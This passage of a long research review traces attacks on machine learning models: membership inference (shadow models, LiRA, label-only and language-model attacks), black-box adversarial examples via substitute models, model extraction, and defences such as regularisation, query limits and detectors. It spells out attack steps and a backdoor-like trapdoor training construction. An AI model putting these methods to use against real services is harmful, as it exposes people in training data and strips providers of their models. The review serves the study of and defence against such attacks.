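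Permission is an awkward criterion for a taxonomy of attacks, because a company compressing its own model may have much the same goal, knowledge and capability as a rival copying it through false accounts. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues had already described compression as a use of extraction "in a non-adversarial setting". The queries and the training can be the same in both cases, so a provider has to judge from other signs, such as the customer's identity and the volume of traffic. The agencies advise US companies to watch for such signs and to make their answers subtly less useful to suspected distillers. A customer suspected by mistake would then pay for worse answers without knowing it.

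## Telling who was in a training set at Google and Amazon, 2016 to 2017

In October 2016, researchers at Cornell Tech posted an attack on the kind of hosted service from which Tramèr and colleagues had copied models. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) asked whether a customer who already has someone's record can find out if the model's owner used it for training. They called this membership inference and described it as essentially a problem geneticists already knew. In 2008, geneticists had shown that an outsider could tell whether a person took part in a study that published only averages.

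### Finding one person in pooled DNA

Genetic studies of a disease often compare patients with healthy people at hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome. A person has two copies of the DNA at each position, and each copy is one of two variants, A or B. The frequency of A in one person is therefore 0, 0.5 or 1. Many studies published only the average frequencies for the group, partly to hide individual participants.

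Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that averages do not hide them. Their method requires the person's own genotype, the group's averages, and the averages for a reference population of similar ancestry. For each position j it calculates

D_j = |Y_j − Pop_j| − |Y_j − M_j|

where Y_j is the frequency of A in the person, Pop_j the frequency in the reference population and M_j the frequency in the group. D_j is positive if the person is closer to the group than to the population.

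Suppose half of all copies in the population are A, and the person has two A copies. If 99 other people match the population average, adding this person raises the group's frequency from 0.5 to 0.505, and D_j is 0.005. Chance differences between groups of 100 people are typically about seven times as large, so one position reveals almost nothing. But small shifts in the same direction add up. With s positions, the test statistic is

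T = mean(D) · √s / SD(D)

where SD(D) is the standard deviation of D across positions. A value well above zero indicates that the person is in the group.

Homer and colleagues tested this on real mixtures of DNA from known people. In mixtures of more than 40 people, they identified every contributor they tested for, including people who had supplied only about 0.1% of the DNA, with no false positives. In mixtures of two people, the method also flagged contributors' close relatives.

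If everyone in the group has a particular disease, learning that someone is in it reveals their diagnosis. The same is true of the training set of a model trained only on patients with that disease. Shokri and colleagues give the example of a model that chooses the dose of a medicine. Anyone whose clinical record was used to train it has presumably taken the medicine. But a model's user sees only its predictions and has no table of averages to compare a person's record with.

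### Training shadow models

Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on. How much more confident depends on the model and the kind of record, and the attacker has no known members of the target's training set from which to learn the difference. Shokri and colleagues solved this with shadow models, which imitate the target but have training data that the attacker knows. The attack has five steps:

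1. Obtain records that resemble the target's training data.
2. Train several shadow models on different selections of these records, each time keeping back an equal number of records.
3. Query each shadow model with its own training records and with those kept back. Mark the outputs "member" or "non-member".
4. Train an attack model to tell the two kinds of output apart, with a separate version for each class.
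5. Query the target with the person's record and give the output to the attack model.

Suppose a hospital's model predicts which of 100 procedures a patient had, and the shadow models typically give the correct procedure a score of 0.95 for members and 0.6 for non-members. If the hospital's model gives Alice's actual procedure a score of 0.97, the attack model will probably classify her as a member. It can also use the other 99 scores, which may differ between members and non-members in less obvious ways.

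Hosted services made the second step easier. Google and Amazon did not tell customers what kind of model they built, but an attacker could upload shadow data to the service that built the target model and get models built in the same way.

An attacker without real records from the same population has three other sources of shadow data:

- **Noisy records.** The attacker has data that roughly resemble the target's. Shokri and colleagues simulated this by changing 10% or 20% of the features in real records.
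- **Published statistics.** The attacker knows how common each feature is and draws each one at random, independently of the others.
- **The target itself.** The attacker searches for records that the target classifies confidently, on the assumption that they resemble its training data.

The search starts from a random record and a chosen class. The attacker changes some features at random and keeps the new record if the target's score for the class has not fallen. After about ten failures in a row, the attacker halves the number of features to change, starting from 128 and stopping at four. Once the class has the highest score and that score is above 0.2, the attacker accepts the record with a probability equal to the score. Each record took 156 queries on average, so the 30,000 records in the experiment took about 4.7 million. Those queries would cost about $2,300 at the minimum price Google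 charged for using other customers' models. The method might fail for detailed photographs, because a random search is unlikely to find a realistic one.

### Results on the two services

In the main experiment, the target model predicted a customer's shopping style from 600 features, each recording whether the customer had bought a certain product. The researchers sorted 197,324 records from a public competition into 100 styles and uploaded 10,000 of the records to each service as training data. They tested the attack on equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

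Shokri and colleagues report a median accuracy of 94% against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's in its default settings. These figures are the attack's median precision across the 100 styles, the share of its "member" verdicts that were right. Its recall, the share of members it found, was close to 100% against both models.

The difference between accuracy and precision matters more when the shadow data are artificial. The table gives results for Google's model. The last column can be calculated from the other two because half of the test records were members.

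| Shadow data | Precision | Recall | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real purchase records | 93.5% | 99.4% | 96% |
| Records drawn from published statistics | 79.5% | 99.1% | 87% |
| Records found by querying the target | 89.6% | 52.6% | 73% |

With no outside data, the attack reached about 90% precision but missed nearly half of the members. The paper's introduction describes this result as 90% accuracy. The attack's overall accuracy was higher with simple statistics about the population than with millions of queries. The search worked worst for shopping styles with few training examples, because it rarely found realistic records for them.

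The hospital experiment used 10,000 of 67,330 Texas hospital stays, and Google's model predicted which of 100 procedures was the patient's main one. The reported accuracy of over 70% is again precision, and the attack achieved it for half of the procedures. Its precision was 65.7% over all procedures and above 85% for more than 20 of them, so the risk to a patient depended heavily on which procedure they had.

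The attack failed completely against some models. The table compares models that Google's service built.

| Data | Classes | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 2 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.7% |
| Purchases | 2 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Purchases | 10 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| Purchases | 20 | 100.0% | 78.1% | 59.0% |
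| Purchases | 50 | 100.0% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| Purchases | 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Places visited in Bangkok | 30 | 100.0% | 67.3% | 67.8% |
| Texas hospital stays | 100 | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

The purchase models leaked more as the number of classes grew, but they also overfitted more, so these rows do not show how much of the leakage came from class count and how much from overfitting. Shokri and colleagues argue that both matter, since a model with more classes has to retain more information about its training data and returns more scores for an attacker to use.

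Overfitting did not fully explain the leakage. The Bangkok model had almost the same gap between training and test accuracy as the 100-class purchase model, but the attack on it was much less precise. Amazon's default purchase model had a larger gap than Google's, at 47 percentage points compared with 34, but leaked less. The researchers conclude that the type of model also matters, though they could not examine either service's models to find out how.

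### Defences that Shokri and colleagues tried

The researchers tested defences on neural networks they had trained themselves, because the services gave customers little or no control over training. The table gives each model's accuracy on new records and the attack's accuracy.

| Defence | Purchases: model | Purchases: attack | Hospital: model | Hospital: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 92% | 55% | 83% |
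| Round scores to one decimal place | 66% | 89% | 55% | 81% |
| Make scores more even | 66% | 84% | 55% | 76% |
| Return only the label | 66% | 66% | 55% | 73% |
| Moderate regularisation | 72% | 77% | 56% | 66% |
| Strong regularisation | 63% | 53% | 35% | 52% |

Rounding confidence scores to one decimal place had stopped the 2015 face attack but hardly affected the membership inference attack, because it can use the large difference between a confident prediction and an uncertain one. Even labels alone leaked some information, because the model made different mistakes on members and non-members, and later attacks were designed to use only the labels.

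Moderate regularisation was the only defence that made the models more accurate while weakening the membership attack. Strong regularisation nearly stopped the attack but lowered the hospital model's accuracy by 20 points. When Zhang and colleagues reconstructed faces by model inversion, more accurate models leaked more, because inversion exploits the general patterns that make a model useful rather than its reliance on individual records.

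Shokri and colleagues also criticised the platforms for training models on customers' data without warning the customers about overfitting. Google's service offered no settings to limit it. The researchers argued that a service should consider leakage as well as accuracy when it chooses a model for a customer.

### Membership advantage and overfitting

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, proved how overfitting and membership inference are related. They define the attack as a game. A referee draws a training set from a population, trains a model on it and flips a coin. Depending on the result, the referee gives the attacker either a record from the training set or a fresh one from the population. The attacker has access to the model and guesses which it is. The attacker's membership advantage is

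advantage = 2 · Pr[correct guess] − 1 = true positive rate − false positive rate

An attack's advantage is its true positive rate, or recall, minus its false positive rate, the share of non-members it wrongly flags. Advantage is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect guessing. The shadow-model attack on Google's 100-class purchase model flagged 99.4% of members and about 7% of non-members, so its advantage was about 0.92.

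Yeom and colleagues then analyse an attack that needs one query and no shadow models. A model's loss on a record measures how wrong its prediction is. If the loss can never exceed B, the attacker answers "non-member" with a probability equal to the loss divided by B. The advantage is then exactly

advantage = (average loss on new records − average loss on training records) / B

The simplest loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The attacker then answers "member" whenever the model predicts the correct label, and the advantage equals the gap between training and test accuracy. For Google's purchase model the advantage is 0.34, so the attacker is right 67% of the time. Overfitting that produces such a gap is therefore enough to leak some membership information. The shadow-model attack had a much larger advantage because it also used the model's scores.

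For regression models such as the warfarin formula, researchers often publish the typical size of the errors on training records and on new records, and an attacker can compare the two. If the errors are normally distributed and typically twice as large on new records, the best attack has an advantage of about 0.32.

Yeom and colleagues also proved that membership inference can work without overfitting, by constructing a training program with a trapdoor. For every training record, the program uses a secret key to create an unusual extra input with a secret label, and trains the model on both. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs. An attacker who knows the key can compute the extra input for any record and check whether the model returns the secret label. With ten keys and two possible labels, a record outside the training set would pass all ten checks by chance about once in 1,000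 times. The researchers trained deep image networks this way with little loss of accuracy.

The construction shows that an owner cannot prove a model safe by measuring its test accuracy. It requires a dishonest supplier of training software, so it does not show that a model trained well with an honest supplier's software leaks information about its training data.

Differential privacy provides the missing guarantee, because its limit on the effect of one record also applies to an attacker's verdict about Alice. Yeom and colleagues proved that

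advantage ≤ e^ε − 1

At ε = 0.1 the limit is about 0.11, so no attacker can be right more than about 55% of the time in this game. At ε = 1 the formula gives 1.72, which sets no limit because an advantage cannot exceed 1. Applying the definition to both "member" and "non-member" verdicts gives a tighter limit of (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), or 0.46 at ε = 1.

Differential privacy, the 2011 taxonomy's measure for its whole privacy category, therefore suits membership inference much better than it suits the warfarin attack. Yeom and colleagues also proved that an attacker who infers attributes better for people in the training data than for others has an advantage in membership inference. The warfarin study found such a gap, of about 3 points.

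### Average accuracy and the people most exposed

Two attacks with the same average accuracy can pose different risks to individuals. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first can expose anyone.

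They found the same problem in a real attack, proposed by Yeom and colleagues, which classes a record as a member of the training set if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. Against a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, the attack was right 60% of the time. But it was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, which it rated most likely to be members. It was always right that the 1% with the highest loss were non-members, so it mainly identified photographs that were not in the training set.

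Carlini and colleagues therefore ask how many members an attack can find while wrongly flagging very few non-members, such as one in 1,000. To do well, an attacker has to consider how difficult each record is. A model may give a typical photograph of a truck a score of 0.99 whether or not it trained on that photograph. It may give an unusual one 0.95 if it trained on it and 0.3 if it did not. An attacker who used a single threshold for all photographs would judge the typical one likelier to be a member, even if the model had trained only on the unusual one. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) likewise reports that calibrating to each record greatly improves these attacks.

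Their own method, the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA, trains shadow models with and without the record in question. It converts each model's score p for the correct label into log(p/(1 − p)), and fits one bell curve to the results from models that trained on the record and another to the rest. It then queries the target and calculates

Λ = (probability density of the target's result if it trained on the record) / (density if it did not)

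A large Λ indicates a member. The table compares three attacks on photographs sorted into 10 or 100 classes. "Members found" is the share of members the attack identified while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members.

| Attack | 10 classes: accuracy | 10 classes: members found | 100 classes: accuracy | 100 classes: members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold on the loss | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
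| Shadow models and an attack model (2016) | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

LiRA improved average accuracy only slightly over the 2016 method but confidently identified many more members. It used 256 shadow models, which took about six minutes each to train, or roughly a day in total on one machine. The attacker could reuse them for every record in the dataset.

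These results weaken the 2016 experiments as evidence of a practical danger. Carlini and colleagues consider the purchase and hospital datasets too simple to generalize from. The 2016 tests also assumed that half of the candidates were members. If only one in 100 candidates were a member, and the attack still flagged 99.4% of members and 7% of non-members, only about 13% of the people it flagged would be members. But the same results also make the danger look greater, since a better attack could expose people whom earlier attacks missed.

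### How much leaks from a well-trained model?

LiRA's success also depended on how the target was trained. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, repeated the ten-class experiment with stronger measures against overfitting. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of members that LiRA identified fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. When they started from a network already trained on a large public collection of images, it fell to 0.5%. These changes also raised the model's accuracy on new photographs from 93.6% to 94.1% and then to 97.0%.

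The original network's average loss was 71 times higher on new photographs than on training ones, even though a gap of about 6 points between training and test accuracy made it seem only mildly overfitted. Accuracy measures only whether the top label is right, but loss also reflects confidence, so an owner who checks only accuracy could miss most of what an attacker would use.

A real attacker must also choose a threshold without knowing who the target's members are. Earlier tests had used the target's own members and non-members to choose the best threshold, but Jebreel and Sánchez used shadow models. They aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001%, but the average rate against the better-regularised networks was 0.033%. If one candidate in 100 was a member, on average 67% of the records LiRA flagged were members, and the figure varied greatly between networks. The records flagged at the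 strictest thresholds also changed between runs, so an owner could not rely on a single test to find the people who needed protection.

The remaining leak is small, but it may still matter to the people it affects. The attack identifies about 52 of every 10,000 members, or 0.5%, and wrongly flags ten of every 10,000 non-members. Carlini and colleagues argue that reliably exposing even a few people in a sensitive dataset violates privacy. Jebreel and Sánchez accept that uncertain results can still give an attacker targets for further investigation. Their results give good reason to expect a carefully trained model to leak less, but they do not replace a privacy guarantee for each person.

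### What does membership reveal?

Josep Domingo-Ferrer, who co-wrote that re-test, raises a more basic objection in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025). He imagines that Alice wants to know whether her neighbour Neil was in a training set. She knows a few facts about Neil, such as his age, job and postcode, and finds that a record with those facts was a member. Most training sets are samples of a population, so the record may belong to someone else who matches those facts, and Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the training set covered the whole population, Alice would know that Neil was in it without any attack.

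Alice might still try to learn something else about Neil, such as his income. But if several members match what she knows about him and have different incomes, she cannot tell which is his. Domingo-Ferrer concludes that an attacker can be certain of learning something new only if the training set is exhaustive and the matching records share a secret. Real training sets rarely meet both conditions, and an owner can prevent the first by training on a sample.

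The argument is convincing for short records that many people share, but much weaker for the records in the 2016 experiments, which had 600 features for each shopper and 6,170 for each hospital stay. Few people would match Neil on every feature. The DNA study is the clearest counterexample, because a genotype at 50,000 positions is almost unique to one person, and the group does not have to include the whole population.

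An attacker who has Neil's full record may have little left to learn from it, but membership can itself be sensitive, as Domingo-Ferrer accepts for a training set containing only patients with one disease. In that case, membership is more informative if the training set leaves most people out. Domingo-Ferrer also describes how an attacker who knows everything in Neil's record except the diagnosis could test one version of the record for each possible disease and see which version appears to be a member.

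The objection also sets a high standard by requiring an inference to be certain. An insurer or employer might act on a strong suspicion, and plausible deniability would then be little comfort to Neil. Domingo-Ferrer argues more convincingly that releasing a model is less risky than releasing the data. Someone with the data can read Neil's record, while someone with the model needs a good attack, a leaky model and considerable knowledge about Neil. The claim matters for policy because differential privacy strong enough to give a meaningful guarantee can reduce a model's accuracy by ten points or more.

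### Membership inference on language models

For a language model, the question is usually whether a particular text was in the training data. A fair test requires members and non-members that are otherwise alike, but tests of language models have often used texts from before the training cut-off as members and later texts as non-members. Anyone can tell, without querying the model, that an article about the 2024 Olympics was not in data collected in 2022. An attack may score well on such a test just by recognising recent names and events, and that score doesn't measure what the model leaks.

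Carlini and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own model. They divided a collection of Wikipedia articles into a million sentences and trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on half of them. LiRA classified membership correctly 65.6% of the time, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% it identified only 1.4% of the members. The model was trained on the same text 20 times, which gave it far more opportunity to memorise sentences than a single pass would.

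Training hundreds of shadow copies of a large commercial model would cost too much, so other attacks try to do without them. In *Pop Quiz Attack*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) turn a text into multiple-choice questions and infer from the model's answers whether it was trained on the text. They tested six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on four datasets. The average AUC was 0.873, so a randomly chosen text from the training set scored higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it about 87% of the time. By their measure, this was 20.6% better than existing attacks.

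This is a high figure for an attack that needs only a model's answers, but AUC is an average over all thresholds, including those with many false positives, so a high AUC does not establish that an attack can identify anyone reliably. Conversely, Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack which identifies 0.1% of members with certainty can have an AUC of only about 0.51. A model may also answer a quiz question correctly because the same fact appeared in other texts, so the non-members in a fair test would have to contain facts that are equally well known. Chen and colleagues also tested instructions, filters and differential privacy as defences, and found that all three weakened the attack but did not stop it.

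## Query access as a separate attacker capability: the 2016 attack on a hosted image classifier

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues), posted in February 2016 and published in 2017, describes an attack that made a hosted image classifier give wrong answers. The attackers only had to send inputs and read the answers. Some months later, others used the same kind of access for different goals: to copy Amazon's models and to check whether particular records were in Google's training data. Jha had also worked on the warfarin and face attacks.

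### Causing errors with nothing but labels

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it, although people still recognise it. The fast gradient sign method makes one from an image x in a single step:

x* = x + ε · sgn(∇c(x))

Here c(x) measures how wrong the model's answer is, and ∇c(x) is its gradient, which the 2015 face attack also used. The attack moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction makes the answer worse. An attacker without white-box access could train a substitute model and use that model's gradient, because an image that fools one model often fools another that does the same task. But the attacker needed their own large labelled dataset to do this.

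Papernot and colleagues got the target to label the data for them. The target was a neural network at MetaMind, a service that trained networks automatically and returned only a label for each query. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits, and 36 hours later they had a classifier that was 94.97% accurate and whose design they did not know. They then attacked it in five steps:

1. Collect a few images of digits that the target has not trained on.
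2. Send them to the target and record its labels.
3. Train a substitute on the labelled images.
4. Alter a copy of each image by changing every pixel by 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), in the direction that raises the substitute's score for the image's label. Adding these copies doubles the collection.
5. Return to step 2 with the new images.

After six rounds, the researchers used the substitute to turn 10,000 test images into adversarial examples. At ε = 0.3, MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of them, compared with about 5% of ordinary images. This substitute had started from 150 images from the same public collection as the training data. Another, started from 100 digits the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, produced an error rate of 78.72%. The changes are visible, since 0.3 is nearly a third of the range from black to white, but the researchers judged that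 people could still read the digits.

The paper reports 6,400 queries, which is 100 images doubled six times. The 84.24% result started from 150 images, so by the same arithmetic it took 9,600 queries.

The substitutes classified only 81% and 67% of digits correctly. In a similar test on traffic signs, attacks built with a 60%-accurate substitute succeeded about as often as those built with 71%-accurate substitutes. An attacker who only wants to cause errors can therefore use a copy that is too inaccurate to replace a paid prediction service.

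In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (May 2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow attacked digit classifiers, each about 92% accurate, that they had trained on Amazon's and Google's hosted services. Amazon's service returned confidence scores, but the researchers discarded them. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that each hosted model misclassified, for two kinds of substitute model.

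| Queries | Amazon: neural network | Amazon: logistic regression | Google: neural network | Google: logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

In the runs with 2,000 queries, the attackers stopped doubling the collection after three rounds and instead altered a random selection of images each round, to stay within a quota or avoid notice. They also reversed the direction of the changes every few rounds. At Google's minimum price for querying another customer's model, 800 queries would have cost 40 cents.

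### The same access serves several goals

In the Berkeley grid, the MetaMind attack is an exploratory integrity attack and membership inference is an exploratory privacy attack. Both require the same access, so a company that restricts its interface to prevent one may also hinder the other. A taxonomy can show this overlap only if it records attackers' capabilities separately from their goals.

The Berkeley axis of influence was too coarse to single out query access. It separates attackers who alter the training data from those who don't, so "exploratory" covers both someone who has downloaded a whole model and someone who only sees whether an email bounced. Papernot and colleagues say their attacker has access to an oracle, a term cryptographers use for a system that answers chosen questions without revealing how it works. A later survey by Papernot and three others, *SoK: Towards the Science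 of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, proposes comparing such attacks by the number of queries and by how much information the oracle returns.

A spammer has much weaker query access and has to infer a mail filter's answers from what happens to real messages. The spammer also can't set the filter's inputs directly, because the filter calculates its own features from each message. Tramèr and colleagues call this an indirect query. Lowd and Meek's method for recovering weights does not work with indirect queries, because it has to adjust one feature at a time. But when Tramèr and colleagues repeatedly retrained a copy on labelled queries, using indirect queries made no major difference for linear models.

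In practice, a hosted model is easier to query than a spam filter. Lowd and Meek's median attack on one of their spam filters took about 25,000 queries. A customer could send that many to Amazon's service in about 42 minutes, at roughly a tenth of a second per query, for around $2.50. A spammer would have to get 25,000 emails to the filter and find out what happened to each one.

### What the hosted services offered

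The table combines descriptions from Fredrikson and colleagues (2015) and Tramèr and colleagues (2016). Customers of all four services could let others query their trained models.

| Service | Could a customer download the model? | Were confidence scores returned? | Could the owner charge outsiders for queries? | Fee per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigML | Yes, if the owner allowed it | Yes, to 5 decimal places | Yes | From $0.10 to $5, depending on subscription |
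| Google | No | Yes | Yes | At least $0.50 |
| Microsoft | Sources disagree | Yes | No | Charged, amount not given |
| Amazon | No | Yes, to 16 significant digits | No | About $0.10 |

Fredrikson and colleagues write that Microsoft's service let owners offer their models for download, while Tramèr and colleagues list it as not allowing downloads. Microsoft may have changed the service between the two papers, or one of the papers may be wrong.

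The services also differed in what they told customers about a model. BigML and Microsoft let customers choose the type of model, while Amazon and Google chose it for them. BigML published the range, mean and standard deviation of every feature in the training data. MetaMind and PredictionIO returned no scores, so a service could operate without them.

### Levels of access

"Black-box" therefore covers several levels of access, which the attacks in earlier sections used in different ways.

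| Access | What the attacker sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | The predicted class | Causing errors in MetaMind's classifier |
| Top scores | Scores for the few likeliest answers | Recovering the last layer of OpenAI models |
| All scores | A score for every class | Copying Amazon's regressions; membership inference with shadow models |
| Scores and training statistics | Scores and published summaries of the training data | Inferring survey answers from BigML's black-box trees |
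| Full download | The model's parameters and anything stored with them | Inferring survey answers from BigML's downloadable trees |

These levels do not form a strict ladder, because a service can publish training statistics whatever else it returns.

Attackers also differed in how many queries they made, from a few dozen to copy a small regression model to millions to reconstruct a face from a neural network.

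Attackers also differ in whether they can adapt each query to earlier answers. They can solve for a regression's weights using random inputs chosen in advance, but tracing a decision tree requires adaptive queries because each answer determines where to look next. When Tramèr and colleagues copied neural networks from labels alone, adapting gave little benefit over random inputs. But Papernot and colleagues, working with images, could not train a useful substitute on random noise.

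Attackers also differ in what they already know about the model and its data. Amazon's digit classifier was a logistic regression, which helps explain why the logistic regression substitute did best after 800 queries. In a local test at ε = 0.4, adversarial examples from a substitute with the target's own architecture fooled the target 76% of the time, compared with 43% to 66% for eight other architectures. These figures suggest that knowing the architecture is a real advantage, although Papernot and colleagues call its effect limited. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an attacker can sometimes get this knowledge through queries, by building a copy for each plausible type of model and keeping the one that matches best. The attacker can use the same query answers to build every copy.

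### Hiding the scores

An attacker can estimate how confident a model is even if the service returns only labels. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) did this by measuring how much a record could change before its label changed.

For logistic regression, this measurement gives exactly the same information as the score. The distance from a record x to the decision boundary is

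distance = (w · x + β) / ‖w‖ = log-odds of the score / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights, taken as a vector. The model of missed hospital appointments in the section on copying had weights of 1.5 and 1, so ‖w‖ is about 1.80. A patient with log-odds of 2 is 1.11 units from the boundary, and one with log-odds of 4 is twice as far away. An attacker who can find these distances can rank patients by the model's confidence without seeing a single score.

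Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected the relationship to hold roughly for neural networks too. They measured a record's distance from the boundary by starting from an input with a different label and moving along the boundary towards the record. A simpler method adds random noise to the record many times and counts how often the label stays the same. They could also shift or rotate an image slightly, which takes only a few queries. Records that kept their label under larger changes were more likely to be in the training set.

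On images, the boundary method did at least as well as an attack that used all the scores. The shifts and rotations did worse, but better than checking once whether the label was correct. On other data, including the purchase and hospital records that Shokri and colleagues had used, the noise method came within 4 percentage points of the score-based attack. It needed up to 10,000 queries per record, while the score-based attack may need only one. At Google's 2016 minimum price, 10,000 queries would cost $5, so testing one person would be cheap but testing thousands would be expensive.

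These tests used small training sets and heavily overfitted models, and they measured average accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members. They therefore support the limited conclusion the researchers draw, that membership inference can work with labels where it works with scores.

The attack also defeated defences that alter the confidence scores but not the labels. MemGuard, for example, adds noise to the scores to mislead an attacker, but it had almost no effect on the label-only attack. The researchers call such defences "confidence masking", after the "gradient masking" that Papernot and colleagues had described in 2016.

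Gradient masking hides information that an integrity attack needs. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier to resist changes of 0.15 per pixel, then attacked it with changes of 0.3. Adversarial examples made from the classifier's own gradient caused errors 10% of the time, while those made from a substitute model caused errors 39% of the time. The training had made the classifier's gradient of little use to an attacker near the training images, but the substitute's gradient was still useful. When the researchers trained the classifier to resist changes of 0.3, the substitute attack succeeded only 1.3% of the time.

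In both cases, the defences that worked changed what the model had learned. In tests by Choquette-Choo and colleagues, only differential privacy and strong regularisation substantially reduced membership leakage, and they did so whether or not the attacker could see scores.

Later attacks reduced the number of queries or extended the method to language models. *OSLO* (2024) presents a "one-shot" label-only attack, which needs only one query to the target for each record. For a language model, label-only access means seeing the generated text without any probabilities. According to *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025), earlier label-only attacks worked well on the data used to personalise a model but barely at all on its original training data. The paper's method, PETAL, estimates the missing probabilities from how close the model's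 words are in meaning to those of the text being tested. On five open models, it did about as well as advanced attacks that use the real probabilities. This comparison does not establish that either kind of attack could reliably expose anyone. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) extends label-only inference from single texts to entities, testing whether a model has seen material in any form about a particular person or thing.

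### Query limits and monitoring

A service that cannot hide enough information can limit the number of queries per customer, which works best against attacks that need many queries. A cap of 10,000 queries per account would stop a single customer from reconstructing a face from a neural network one pixel at a time, but it would have allowed most of the 2016 attacks on Amazon and Google.

Papernot and colleagues had already pointed out that several colluding users could split the queries. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic alleged in February 2026 fit this pattern, averaging roughly 670 exchanges per account, fewer than many honest customers would need.

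Attackers can also learn more from each query. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) describes an attack that uses an image generator to help copy a classifier. With 5,000 queries to a model that sorted small photographs into ten classes, the copy reached 81.58% accuracy. An earlier method, DisGuide, reached 12.57% with the same number of queries, barely better than guessing. A query limit low enough to stop older attacks may therefore be too high now, because an attacker can get general knowledge of what images look like from the generator instead of from queries.

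Some defences try to make a classifier's answers less useful for copying it. *MISLEADER* (2025) does this with a group of distilled models. On the same kind of photographs, a standard attack on an undefended classifier produced a copy with 85.4% accuracy, and an earlier defence reduced this to 68.5%. With *MISLEADER*, the copy's accuracy was at least 5% lower than with any earlier defence tested, and it stayed low even when the attacker had many more queries.

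Defenders can monitor the queries themselves for suspicious patterns. Most of the images sent in the MetaMind attack, for example, were slightly altered versions of earlier ones. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists precision and recall among the usual measures for such detectors. As with membership inference, precision in a test can be misleading if the cases to be detected are rare in practice. If one customer in 1,000 is an attacker, and a detector catches 95% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers, only about 9% of flagged customers are attackers.

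In the most recent comparison, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested six extraction attacks and ten defences, including three query detectors, on language models that return only text. They allowed the attacker between 100 and 10,000 queries. They found that a defence's effectiveness depends on the attack, so success against one attack is weak evidence that the defence will stop another.

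Detectors have an especially difficult task here because four of the six attacks take their queries from the same pool, which includes real users' chat messages, school mathematics and trivia questions. These attacks differ only in how they train the copy afterwards, which a detector never sees. The benchmark also includes two attackers that adapt to defences, but both do so by rewording the model's answers before training on them. Unlike the customers in Anthropic's allegations, neither disguises its queries or spreads them over many accounts.

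## Confidentiality becomes a main category: the survey by Papernot and colleagues, 2016 to 2018

In November 2015, Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel of Pennsylvania State University and four co-authors published a taxonomy of attacks on neural networks in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. It gave the attacker four possible goals: to lower the network's confidence, or to cause any wrong answer, a chosen wrong answer, or a chosen wrong answer for a chosen input. All four are integrity violations. Two of the co-authors, Fredrikson and Jha, had worked on the warfarin and face attacks, so they knew that models could leak information. The taxonomy left out leaks because the paper was about adversarial examples.

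A year later, Papernot and McDaniel wrote a broader survey with Arunesh Sinha and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge") puts confidentiality beside integrity and availability. It came out in November 2016, about two months after Tramèr and colleagues' extraction attacks and one month after Shokri and colleagues' membership inference, and it covers both. It cites the Berkeley taxonomy of 2006 but not the 2011 version, which already had a privacy category. The new attacks therefore probably did more than the Berkeley taxonomy to make confidentiality a category in the survey.

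### Goals and the pipeline

Papernot and colleagues look at attacks in two ways, the first of which uses the three classic security goals. They define confidentiality "with respect to the model or its training data". An attacker breaches it by exposing the model's structure or parameters, which may be valuable intellectual property, or the data used in training, such as patient records. Copying one of Amazon's regressions and finding a shopper in the training set of Google's model are both confidentiality attacks under this definition. The definition also covers the car insurance formula that Lowd and Meek had mentioned, which fell outside the 2011 privacy category.

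The second view follows data through the system to show where an attacker can reach it. In a self-driving car, a camera photographs a traffic sign, software turns the photograph into numbers, the model returns a probability for each kind of sign, and the car brakes. An attacker can interfere at any of these stages. During training, before the system is used, an attacker may also read the training data, add to it, change it, or tamper with the learning algorithm.

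### The table of attacks on trained models

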